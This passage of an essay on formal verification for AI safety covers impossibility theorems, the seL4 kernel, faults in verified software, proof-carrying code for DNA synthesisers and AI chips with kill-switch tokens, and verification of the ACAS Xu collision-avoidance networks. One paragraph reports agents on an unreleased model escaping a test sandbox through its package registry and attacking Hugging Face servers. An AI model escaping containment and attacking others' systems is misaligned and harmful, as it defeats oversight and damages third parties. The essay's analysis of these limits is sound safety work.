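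But the theorem assumes that Φ turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one, and an update procedure that never does so falls outside it. The cart could relearn its route through the warehouse every night for ever, provided no update touches the braking rule. It would never stop changing, and one proof would cover every version. Gumbau Mezquita allows for restrictions of this kind and counts them as a loss of generality. On that reading, what nobody can certify is *unrestricted* self-modification, and it isn't clear why anyone would want a certificate for that. (A system that has to trust its successor's proofs runs into a separate obstacle, Löb's theorem, which belongs with agents that act only on proof.)

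Another of the theorems shows that any verifier that checks a system's behaviour on only finitely many inputs can wrongly approve a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on others. This is a familiar limit on testing, and it doesn't apply to a proof that works from the code.

### Checkers that admit ignorance

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, look at systems that may answer "don't know". They prove that a safe and trusted system cannot be an AGI, which sounds alarming until one reads the definitions:

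- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim.
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an AGI if, for every problem to which a human has a provably correct solution, it has some chance of finding the solution too.

In the simplest case, the proof takes a system A that always returns some answer, and a program G that queries A about whether G always finishes. If A returns yes, G loops forever, and otherwise G stops. A safe A can't return yes, because that answer would be false. So G stops, and anyone who trusts A can prove this by the same argument, even though A can't return the correct answer.

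The same trick works on people. If Alice says only true things, she will never say "Alice will never say this sentence". The sentence is therefore true, and everyone except Alice can say so, but we learn very little about Alice's abilities. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that humans reason better than machines in general. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, the version published in 2026, replaces "safe" with "accurate", which fits the definition much better, and adds a theorem about systems that check whether other programs ever enter harmful states.

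Their result adds to Turing's because a version of it applies when time is limited. For any time limit T, there is a program that provably doesn't halt within T steps, but A can't output that answer unless it runs for nearly T steps. So one can't dismiss the result by pointing out that real computations are finite. Still, a safety checker should return "don't know" when given a program written to make it fail.

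Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, reaches a conclusion that would matter more if it followed. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. It is low for a million zeros and high for a record of a million coin tosses. Hasan encodes an AI's input, its output and the policy it must obey as a single string x, and writes P(x) for "the output obeys the policy". The theorem is that for any sound formal theory there is a limit beyond which the theory proves no statement of the form

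> P(x) and K(x) > n.

Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all policy-compliant behaviour above a certain complexity. But the obstacle is proving that the behaviour is complex, K(x) > n, and not that it complies with the policy, P(x). Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a formal theory can't prove K(x) > n for any x when n is large enough, so it can't prove the combined statement "P(x) and K(x) > n" either. P(x) alone may be easy to prove. Suppose the policy is "brake if the wall is within 25 metres", the input is a million random bits of sensor noise followed by the reading "10 metres", and the output is "brake". The string is very complex, but a verifier needs to check only the reading and the output. Hasan sensibly recommends attaching a proof to each output instead of relying on a general verifier, but this works only if the theory can prove P(x).

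### One bad run

*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026), the latest and most careful of the recent papers, uses two standard labels from logic. A Σ1 ("sigma-one") statement has the form "at least one case passes this check", where the check is one a computer can complete. A Π1 ("pi-one") statement has the form "every case passes this check". "This program is unsafe" is Σ1 because a single input that leads to a violation proves it, and anyone can rerun the program to confirm. "This program is safe" is Π1 because it covers every input and every length of run. Testing can therefore prove a program unsafe with one bad run, but it can prove a program safe only if the runs are known to cover every case.

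Kang and Kim prove that a cleverer attacker doesn't remove this asymmetry. Suppose an AI proposes attacks on a program and, by some rule, eventually stops and reports that none worked. However well it chooses its attacks, it will miss infinitely many unsafe programs. If it missed only finitely many, one could correct it with a list of them and get the perfect checker that Turing ruled out.

A proof can still cover infinitely many runs, as the cart's does, by using an invariant, a property that every step preserves (there, p + v²/(2b) ≤ W). "This program has a proof of safety" is a Σ1 statement, so people can set one AI to search for an attack and another to search for a proof, and if either succeeds, the question is settled. Kang and Kim state that undecidability doesn't prevent anyone from proving a particular program safe. They add that some safe programs have no proof in a given theory,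 in which case both searches would run forever.

### Does every safe system have a proof?

Omohundro thinks this last case needn't worry us. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. They argue that because computers have finitely many states, a safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a powerful enough AI may find a way to do it.

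In logic, a model is any structure in which the axioms are true (not an environment model). The usual axioms of arithmetic are true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also of structures with extra "numbers" larger than all of these. Completeness guarantees a proof only for statements that are true in those other structures too. A program only has to be safe in the ordinary structure, since a real run takes an ordinary number of steps.

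Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that a safety property can hold without being provable from a given set of axioms. Suppose a controller keeps a cart parked while it searches for a contradiction in the axioms, and drives the cart into a wall if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the cart never moves. But the axioms can't prove this, because consistent axioms strong enough for basic arithmetic can't prove their own consistency. The completeness theorem then implies that the axioms have a nonstandard model in which the search succeeds, but only after a "number" of steps that no real computer could reach. Stronger axioms would prove this cart safe, but the same method could then be used to build another cart whose safety they couldn't prove.

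That controller needs unlimited memory, and Tegmark and Omohundro were writing about finite machines. They are right that a proof exists for any safe finite machine, though completeness isn't needed to show it. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so if it is safe, a list of every state it can reach is a proof. But 1,024 bytes of memory allow about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states, so the argument doesn't guarantee a proof short enough for anybody to write down.

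The argument has a worse problem with the cart itself, because whether the cart hits the wall depends on more than its computer. Suppose the axioms describe the computer, the motor and the wall, but not how well the floor grips. Then no proof shows that the cart stops in time, and by completeness there is a counterexample consistent with the axioms, such as a warehouse with an icy floor. But suppose the actual floor stays dry, so the cart always stops in time and is safe even though the axioms don't prove it. Adding an axiom about the floor makes a proof possible, but brings back the question of model adequacy.

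Tegmark and Omohundro's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. Capable attackers will look for flaws, and a complicated system without a good argument for its safety probably contains some. But people may not be able to follow the advice outside a computer. Tegmark and Omohundro want safety proofs for drones and DNA synthesis machines, and *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that no technology we use in the physical world has such a proof today.

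### The exit in the package registry

The theorems of Turing, Rice and Gödel limit what a general checker can do and what a fixed set of axioms can prove. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, class them as limits on deduction and conclude that they rule out 100% guarantees of security. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) goes further and holds that even if somebody built a safe system, nobody could prove it safe. Its support for this is partly an intuition, not a theorem, that extremely complex systems have no interesting provable properties. The rest is a remark by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a proof about a real AGI might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Goertzel's point is about whether the proof's model matches the world, and it would stand even if every true statement of mathematics had a short proof.

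Kang and Kim recount a July 2026 incident that shows the same gap in ordinary engineering. Agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model were doing hacking exercises in an isolated test environment, with the usual safeguards switched off. They escaped through the package registry, the one component with limited internet access. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ran code on dozens of its servers. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand, but the tests treated the registry as only a way to fetch software packages, when it could also be made to send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim observe that a proof based on the same description would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped. They list four conditions for relying on such a proof, one of which is that the description fits the deployed system. No undecidability theorem prevented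 OpenAI from writing a better description, but someone would have had to find out what the registry could do.

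## Verified software and the plan to put AI behind it

For a few pieces of software, people have written a sufficiently detailed description and finished the proof. The best known is seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system. A kernel controls the hardware and determines which programs may use which parts of memory, so whoever takes over the kernel controls the machine. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research institute, reported in *seL4* that they had proved their kernel correct. Their theorem covers any program that people run on the kernel, which is about as unknown an environment as a theorem can cover, but it leaves open whether the outcomes will be good.

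### What Klein and colleagues proved

They began with an abstract specification, which fixes what the kernel should do in response to every request a program can make, but not how it should do it. The theorem is then

> everything the kernel's C code can do is something the specification allows.

Under the specification, the kernel never crashes or writes past the end of a block of memory, so the C code never does either. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor). The proof is about 200,000 lines long in the proof assistant Isabelle and took roughly 20 person-years, including work on the tools. Testing and ordinary use had already revealed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof revealed another 144.

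Because the specification concerns only the kernel's own responses, it can hold whatever runs on top, including a program that an attacker wrote to break it. The theorem leaves much less open about what lies underneath. In 2009 it assumed that:

- the compiler translates the C code correctly;
- the assembly code is right;
- the code that starts up the machine, about 1,200 lines, leaves everything in the proper state;
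- the processor and memory work as their manuals describe;
- no device that can write directly to memory overwrites the kernel.

In 2013 Thomas Sewell and colleagues removed the compiler from this list by proving that the compiled program matches the C code. Nobody can remove the hardware in the same way, because a proof about code has to assume something about how the machine running it behaves.

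None of this guarantees a good outcome. If the cart's controller runs on seL4 but has the wrong figure for the brakes, the kernel will still pass the resulting dangerous commands to the motor, as its specification requires.

### Attackers inside a helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted to know whether software like this keeps real attackers out. Its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) started in 2012 and rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Kevin Hartnett recounts in *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016) that at the start of the programme, a team of hired attackers could have taken over the helicopter almost as easily as they could break into a home Wi-Fi network. The engineers then divided its software into compartments and used seL4 to keep them isolated from one another.

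In the summer of 2015, the attackers had six weeks to try again. DARPA started them with access to a compartment that ran inessential functions such as the camera, but they couldn't get from there to the flight controls.

This is evidence for model adequacy that no proof can supply. Skilled people spent six weeks looking for something the real machine could do that the model ruled out, and failed. But they were one team with one deadline, and they were trying to seize the helicopter, so their failure is little evidence that it flies safely. The design is perhaps more instructive than the result. Nobody had to prove anything about the camera software, however flawed it was, because it was well isolated from the rest of the system.

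### Faults around the proofs

Other verified systems have done worse in the parts that their proofs rely on but do not cover. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep data consistent across several computers: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools, including one bug that could cause a tool to report success when the prover had crashed.

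A specification can stay wrong for a long time if nobody runs the proof. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) describes this happening in libcrux, a cryptographic library. Symbolic Software and CE Labs are in a bitter dispute and this is one side's account, though anyone can redo the arithmetic. The encryption scheme compresses numbers by rounding them. To reverse this, the published standard adds half the divisor before dividing, but the libcrux specification always adds 1,664, so with the coarsest rounding it turns a compressed 0 into 832. The program was correct, so a completed proof would have exposed the mismatch, but the build settings made the proof tool accept that module unchecked. Under the default settings, the tool also accepted a lemma that every 12-bit number fits into a single bit.

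Hardware has broken assumptions that looked much safer. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program can flip bits in memory it has no permission to write, by repeatedly reading the neighbouring rows. Researchers at Google soon used this effect, called Rowhammer, to take over a machine's kernel. seL4's theorem doesn't apply on such memory, because it depends on the memory keeping what the kernel stored in it.

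Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, is subtler. A modern processor guesses which instructions come next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded work leaves traces in the processor's cache that another program can detect by timing its own memory accesses. This can leak secrets even though every instruction returns its documented result. The 2009 specification doesn't cover timing, so seL4 could satisfy it throughout a Spectre attack. Spectre is therefore a failure of specification adequacy for anyone who wanted the kernel to keep secrets, whereas Rowhammer is a failure of model adequacy.

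Omohundro's answer is to model more of the physics. Commenting on *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, a list of research projects he and Ben Goldhaber drew up in 2024, he suggested that a full solution to Rowhammer would probably include modelling the electromagnetism and materials of the memory chip. Engineers might then prove which access patterns are dangerous and translate software into versions that avoid them. He also noted that an adversary may attack at a deeper level of physics than the engineers modelled, for instance by tampering with the manufacture of steel beams. So the models must include weaknesses in their own assumptions, and it isn't obvious how far that modelling has to go.

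AI systems now also search for such faults. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a test in which a Claude agent examined the verified version of the compression library zlib. All the theorems had been removed so that the agent wouldn't know the code was supposed to be correct. Over a weekend, it ran the library on 105 million deliberately awkward inputs. It found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found a way to crash the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified, and a serious fault in the Lean runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

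The runtime fault is a simple integer overflow. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, but a 64-bit integer returns to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If the size stated in a file is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum wraps round to 23, and the program then reads far more than 23 bytes of data into a 23-byte space. A 156-byte file is enough to trigger the fault. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had it, and every proof about a compiled Lean program had relied on the runtime being correct.

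So verification worked where people applied it, which is a better record than the list of failures might suggest. But an attacker can still attack the parts that weren't verified.

### Requests that carry proofs

If verified walls can contain bad camera software, perhaps they could contain an AI. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro proposed a version of this in which nobody needs to understand the AI or trust it. They built on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program arrives with a proof that it obeys certain rules, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. They wanted to extend this from programs to physical actions. A DNA synthesiser, which builds DNA molecules from a sequence of letters sent to it, would work roughly like this:

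1. People write a specification of what the machine may make.
2. An AI, possibly a hostile one, designs a sequence and writes a proof that it meets the specification.
3. A secure chip inside the synthesiser checks the proof.
4. The machine makes the DNA only if the proof is valid. If anyone tampers with the chip, its sensors notice and it erases its cryptographic keys.

Drones would need a proof before they flew, and the processors that run AI would execute only programs that carried one. Tegmark explained in a talk that December that "provable" was meant in a strong sense, with the harm impossible under the laws of physics. (The 2023 paper also hopes that the AI systems themselves will eventually be proof-carrying programs, with neural networks used mainly to discover the algorithms. The plan for the synthesiser doesn't depend on that.)

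As with a proof assistant, the attraction is that the trusted side only has to check the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro write that even the most powerful AI can't fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem. That is true of mathematics, but a checker with a bug can accept an invalid proof. Using several checkers is supposed to prevent this, yet the false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture got past both Lean's kernel and Nanoda, an independently written checker (Openwall, 2026). According to Lean's own notes, Nanoda didn't share the kernel's bug but had an unrelated one, and a single proof could exploit both.

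Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another fault, found through GPT-5.6. When a program requested one byte from an extremely distant position in a piece of text, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string, while the compiled code gave the whole text. Anyone who let a proof rely on both could derive a contradiction and, from that, prove any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem. This fault wasn't in the kernel, and Lean lists reliance on compiled code as an extra axiom, so a careful user would have noticed. A synthesiser's chip would have to check every request at least as carefully, against an opponent that can keep trying.

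These faults look fixable, though step 1 is a harder problem. A checker for a synthesiser could be far smaller than Lean's, and its builders could verify it.

### What "safe for humans" would mean

Tegmark and Omohundro introduce the synthesiser in a story about terrorists who use AI to design a deadly virus. In a world of provable infrastructure, they write, the AI that designs molecules would synthesise only what was "provably safe for humans", and the DNA machine would not operate without a proof of safety. This could refer to several theorems.

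The easiest to prove concerns a list. Suppose L is a list of the genomes of known dangerous viruses. The property to prove of a sequence s might be

> no stretch of 50 letters in s appears in any genome on L.

This is precise, and it would stop somebody from simply ordering smallpox. The AI doesn't need to supply a proof, since the machine can run the comparison itself. Sending a proof with a request is useful only when a property is hard to establish but easy to check. But the theorem would also be true of a new virus, or of an old one with a letter changed every 49 places, because neither is on the list.

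At the other extreme is the literal reading:

> whatever anyone does with s, nobody comes to harm.

This fails even for DNA that has nothing to do with viruses. Drug companies make insulin by putting the human insulin gene into microbes. Insulin keeps people with diabetes alive, but an overdose can kill. So some use of the insulin gene harms somebody, and the statement is false. It is also false for much other useful DNA. A machine that required this theorem would be safe only because it couldn't do its job.

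People actually want a guarantee somewhere in between, something like "s does not help anyone to start an epidemic". Proving that requires a description of what s does in a cell, how an infection spreads through a body, and what laboratories can do with a partial result. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is mostly about how far we are from having such a description. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its harm. A simulation would also need data on the body's initial state. Google researchers spent years mapping a millionth of one human brain. That map filled 1,400 terabytes, so a map of the whole brain would fill 1.4 billion.

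One reader called this a straw man because the actual proposals were for narrower things that don't require simulating a body, such as synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That is a fair description of the later proposals, but it is a little generous to the 2023 paper, which uses the broader wording "safe for humans". Omohundro has since taken the narrower position himself. Replying to Dickson's critics and supporters, he listed determining which DNA sequences are safe among the "magical" uses of formal methods that he was not proposing, at least not yet.

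He also had a better answer to the point about simulation, which is that a proof puts bounds on what a system can do without simulating it, as the cart theorem does with the cart's brakes. That removes the need to simulate 36 trillion cells, but for DNA nobody knows what to bound. Brakes slightly better than the minimum make the cart slightly safer, whereas a slight change in a virus's genetic sequence may determine whether it is harmless or spreads.

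The prospects are better for processors, because some of the rules people might want concern only the processor. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest AI programs with an expiry date, hardware that works only in certain places, and chips that stop unless a regulator keeps sending them cryptographic tokens. It is reasonable to try to prove that such a chip does nothing after its last token expires, just as it is to prove a property of seL4. The chip would give people a way to switch an AI off, but the theorem would not show that they would know when to use it.

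### Secure against the world, or harmless to it

A commenter on Dickson's post who likes proof-carrying code used the example of a C program to explain why some of these theorems are much harder to prove than others. One can readily prove that the program has no buffer overflows, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. With more work, one might prove that it does exactly what its specification requires on any input. It is much harder to prove that the program will never send a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in an old MySQL database server somewhere on the internet.

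Written out, the difference is in what the theorem has to range over. Security is a claim of the form

> for every input x, program P responds to x as specified.

The code of P is available, and x is just data. Harmlessness is a claim of the form

> for every system Q that P can reach, P does not make Q fail.

The proof here requires the code of every Q, including the bugs nobody has found. The commenter added that this is the favourable case because software, unlike biology, can in principle be known completely.

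Omohundro in effect turns the problem of harmlessness back into one of security. If the database server had its own proof that no request can break it, P couldn't break it, and nobody would need to prove anything about P. He wants all of humanity's infrastructure rebuilt this way, and expects AI to do most of the work. For software, this seems right to me in principle, but it would be an enormous task, because every Q would need its proof before the hostile AI arrives. The approach fails for the synthesiser, where Q is a person, because engineers can't replace a human body with a verified one as they can a vulnerable server.

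Another reader pointed out that an AI might avoid the protected infrastructure and build its own, underground or off the planet. Omohundro agreed that this problem could be huge. In the end state he envisions, every AI must run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before that to be the most dangerous.

In the same discussion, Omohundro offered bridges as proof that engineering models can be trusted. About five million bridges exist, and they rarely fall down. Engineers have precise rules for building them, so one could write the rules in Lean and have an AI prove that its design follows them. The reply was that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could look for a design that obeys every rule and still falls down. Omohundro accepted that current practice wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary,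 which is why he wants stronger rules. But in his plan an untrusted AI writes the designs, so the rules have to be strong enough from the start.

Dickson raises a more mundane difficulty. Even if the synthesiser comes with a valid proof, its owner still needs to know that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with the same wiring and no hidden extras. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves mention an attack in which a chip contains one additional capacitor, which a rare instruction slowly charges until it opens a back door. They would guard against this by protecting the factory and tracking each chip after it leaves. Dickson concludes that any such proof would need to be accompanied by intensive and continuous physical inspection. The two views are largely compatible, since tracking and tamper sensors are a form of inspection. Both imply that the proof is one piece of evidence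 among many, most of which aren't mathematical.

### A bet about a lock

A mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick, one of the projects on Goldhaber and Omohundro's list, would test much of this on a small scale. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had earlier offered the prize for a proof about an image classifier, called the project "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet against its success. Omohundro doesn't bet, but another commenter put up $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

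Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless somebody has produced a lock design with a formal proof that it can't be mechanically picked, and has made at least three of the locks. The design must be public and allow at least a thousand different keys. If these conditions are met, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one of the locks. At these odds, the taker needs about a 9% chance of winning to break even. The taker later reported that their estimate had fallen below 10%, because they had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had.

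Even a lock needs a specification, and the commenters soon had trouble deciding what counts as picking one. Does it count if a robot arm takes the key out of the owner's pocket, or if an electronic key feels its way to the right shape? Omohundro would handle the electronic key by separating the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that compares it with the correct pattern, so that nothing an attacker can touch reveals the pattern. This is a good idea and shows what proof can contribute to a design, but whether any real lock keeps the two parts separate depends on how it is physically built. A reader of Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026), about a different lock, argued that any mechanism must behave measurably differently when the right key goes in, and that somebody with good enough instruments could detect this from outside. Another answered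 that unpickable locks do exist if the picker's effort is limited, and a theorem would have to state that limit.

### Faster proofs

In mid-2024 Goldhaber and Omohundro described a hopeful scenario in which AI would start rewriting the world's software in verified form in 2025, and software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear. That hasn't happened, although the tools for producing verified software have improved very quickly.

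Tegmark reported in November 2025 that AI systems given a formal specification could write both the program and an accepted proof in 82% of cases in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. For the proving alone, success had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. These numbers are a year old and probably well out of date. Ten AI agents produced the verified zlib, whereas seL4 took 20 person-years. Cost has been the main reason so little software has a proof, since few organisations could ever afford one on the scale of seL4's, but this obstacle is disappearing.

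In those tests, though, a person supplies the specification. In Syme's *Lean Squad* (2026), AI agents wrote the specifications too. They read existing code, decided what it was supposed to do, and proved more than 1,200 theorems about three programs. An AI that infers the specification from the code may only prove that the code does what it does. But the agents also found real bugs in a drone's autopilot, so at least some of their specifications did more than restate the code's behavior.

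Security specialists seem to regard this work as useful but not as a complete solution. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts from industry, government and civil society what matters most for securing AI. Formal verification of security properties, such as preventing an AI from copying itself or its data out, ranked ninth in the top ten. Hatfield-Dodds takes a similar view in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he says he likes formal verification and objects only to papers that claim too much for it.

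Making proofs easier to produce does shorten the list of assumptions. The archive reader that crashed and the connecting code where Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs were unverified largely because verifying them was too much work, and AI can now do that work. It can also try to break the assumptions that remain. But proofs still assume, much as they did in 2009, that the processor and memory work as their manuals describe and that the people who decide what the software should do want the right thing.

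Tegmark's group is working on a formally verified version of the messaging app Signal. If it succeeds, users will have very good reason to believe that only the members of a group can read its messages. That guarantee would not have prevented the leak of March 2025, because the journalist who read US officials' messages about air strikes on Yemen was a member of their Signal group. The national security adviser had added him by accident.

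## Neural networks that steer aircraft

The programmers of seL4 knew what each line of their code was for, which helped them prove it correct. Training, rather than a programmer, sets a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, and people usually can't tell from them what the network will do. A program called a verifier can still prove things about the network, and researchers have tried this most on a family of small networks that keep aircraft apart.

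ACAS Xu is an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it takes in the distance, direction, heading and speed of another aircraft and gives one of five pieces of advice: carry on ("clear of conflict"), or make a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looked up the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which its developers feared was too much for certified aircraft hardware. They tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft are at the same altitude. It takes in five numbers and returns a score for each of the five pieces of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

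Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network's inputs vary continuously, so an input that the network handles badly can always lie between two tested inputs. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to cover every possible input.

### Two units, worked by hand

Each ACAS Xu network contains 300 units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights and adds them up. If the total is positive, the unit is on and passes the total along. Otherwise it is off and passes along zero. Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But 300 units can be on or off in 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

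A network with two units can show how a verifier works. Suppose the cart slows down when it drifts out of its lane. The input x is the drift in metres, from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The first unit outputs x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The second outputs −x if x is negative and zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs to get y, which is how much the cart should slow down. We want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5, so the verifier searches for a counterexample, an x between −1 and 1 that makes y greater than 1.5.

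1. It bounds each unit over the whole range. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. That leaves the question open.
2. It splits the problem. If x is at least 0, the second unit is off, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit is off, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.

Neither case contains a counterexample, so the property holds for every x in the range. The first bound was too loose because it allowed both units to be fully on at once, which never happens. If the property had been "y never exceeds 0.8", the first case would have contained a counterexample such as x = 0.9, which anyone could confirm by running the network on that input.

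Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, combines these steps with a standard method for solving linear inequalities. It delays splitting a unit as long as possible, because each split may double the work. After it had split about a tenth of the units, the bounds often determined the state of every other unit. No known method is fast on every network, and there probably isn't one, because the problem is NP-complete.

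### What one of the ten properties says

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. The third applies when all of these hold:

- the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away;
- it is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead;
- its heading differs from ours by at least 3.10 radians, where π would be exactly opposite;
- we are flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

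The property is that if an aircraft is coming straight at us, "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score, so the network always advises some kind of turn. Reluplex proved this in just under eight hours for all 42 networks the property was meant to apply to.

Seven of the ten properties held in every case Reluplex finished checking. It ran out of time on one property and found counterexamples to the other two. One counterexample was an input for which a network's output differed from the original table. The other showed behaviour that turned out to be acceptable, so the error was in the specification.

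The third property guarantees that the network won't advise carrying on, but the turn it advises comes too late to help. The aircraft are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so if they are at the same altitude they will meet in less than a second. In that time, even a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves our aircraft at most about 22 feet sideways. Whatever the network advises, the aircraft will pass within 500 feet of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision.

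### A turn into the intruder's path

To find out whether the advice prevents collisions, one has to analyse the closed loop, meaning the networks and the aircraft together, each acting on the other over time. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this under generous assumptions. The sensors are perfect. Our aircraft keeps a constant speed and follows all advice exactly and at once, and the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. A real system would have to cope with much worse, but it should at least be safe under these conditions. (Some assumption about the intruder is unavoidable, because a faster aircraft that is trying to hit ours can do so whatever the networks advise.)

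Their method works backwards from the collisions:

1. Round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network receives them, so that it has only finitely many possible inputs and behaves like a large table.
2. Divide all possible near-collisions into small sets, 1,267,200 of them in the first attempt.
3. For each set, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and run the networks to see whether they would have given the advice that leads to the collision. Discard the positions where they would not.
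4. Repeat, second by second, until no positions are left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is where encounters begin.

If no trail reaches the beginning of an encounter, the system with rounding is safe. If one does, Bak and Tran replay that encounter on the original networks without rounding. If the replay ends safely, they make the grid finer and try again. They proved that this procedure eventually produces either a safety proof for the rounded system or a collision in the original one.

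It produced a collision within a minute. In the most worrying encounter, our aircraft is flying at 114 feet per second (78 mph) when an intruder approaches from behind and to the left at 1,100 feet per second (750 mph). The intruder's course will take it behind our aircraft and then past it on the right. If neither aircraft turned, they would miss each other by about 4,250 feet, as calculated from the starting positions in the published trace. For the first seven seconds the system advises nothing. Then, with the intruder still 54,500 feet away, it advises a weak right turn and keeps advising right turns for the next 54 seconds. By then our aircraft has turned almost 90 degrees, into the intruder's path, and the two are 254 feet apart.

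Other collisions had other causes. In one, the system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but our aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. In another, the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, as the intruder passed directly behind our aircraft. At that point the angle the network receives jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the intruder has barely moved. Bak and Tran think the jump probably caused the collision.

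Researchers proved that the version of the system with rounding is safe when the aircraft it steers flies at 1,000 feet per second or more. They checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof does not cover the original system, in which they found a collision at 964 feet per second.

Random testing would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated random encounters in batches of 1.5 million and found an average of 17 collisions per batch when the aircraft were at equal altitude. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and the altitudes converged, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained no collisions. Developers usually judge such systems by how much they reduce collisions in simulation, but a system can reduce the total while causing some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

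Reluplex's proofs are unaffected by any of this. The third property has the form

> for every input x in region R, the network's advice on x is not "clear of conflict",

while Bak and Tran's result has the form

> for some starting position s, following the network's advice from s leads to a collision.

Both are true. The third property didn't apply to the fatal encounter because the intruder came from behind. More importantly, no single piece of advice in that encounter was obviously wrong. A gentle right turn looks harmless when the nearest aircraft is ten miles away, but nearly a minute of such turns caused the collision.

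A property of single outputs can be enough for safety if somebody also proves that satisfying it keeps the system safe. The cart's braking rule constrains one command at a time, and the proof that obeying it keeps the cart off the wall uses the equations for the cart's motion and the strength of its brakes. The ten ACAS Xu properties also constrain single outputs, but they came without such a proof.

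### How large a network can be

Researchers compare their verifiers every year at a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026, three of the 13 tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, each in under two minutes. These questions included the property on which Reluplex ran out of time. Reluplex had spent more than four days on the first property.

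One of those three tools, Vibecheck, came second overall, scoring only slightly below a verifier that research groups have been developing for years. Its makers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. So AI is also reducing the work needed to produce this kind of proof.

The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool proved all 18 of the properties set for it. Each property was that small changes to a particular picture, sometimes to one pixel and sometimes to all 150,528 of its values, don't change the label. But VGG16 has a simpler structure than transformers, the harder-to-verify networks used as language models. The networks in the benchmark for vision transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and labelled only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly. Their designers had made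 them small so that verification would be feasible, but the winning tool still proved only 123 of the 200 properties.

By comparison, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2025, has about a trillion. Kimi K2 has about 7,000 times as many parameters as VGG16 and more than ten million times as many as the small transformers. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that even a model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle, and the competition results are consistent with this.

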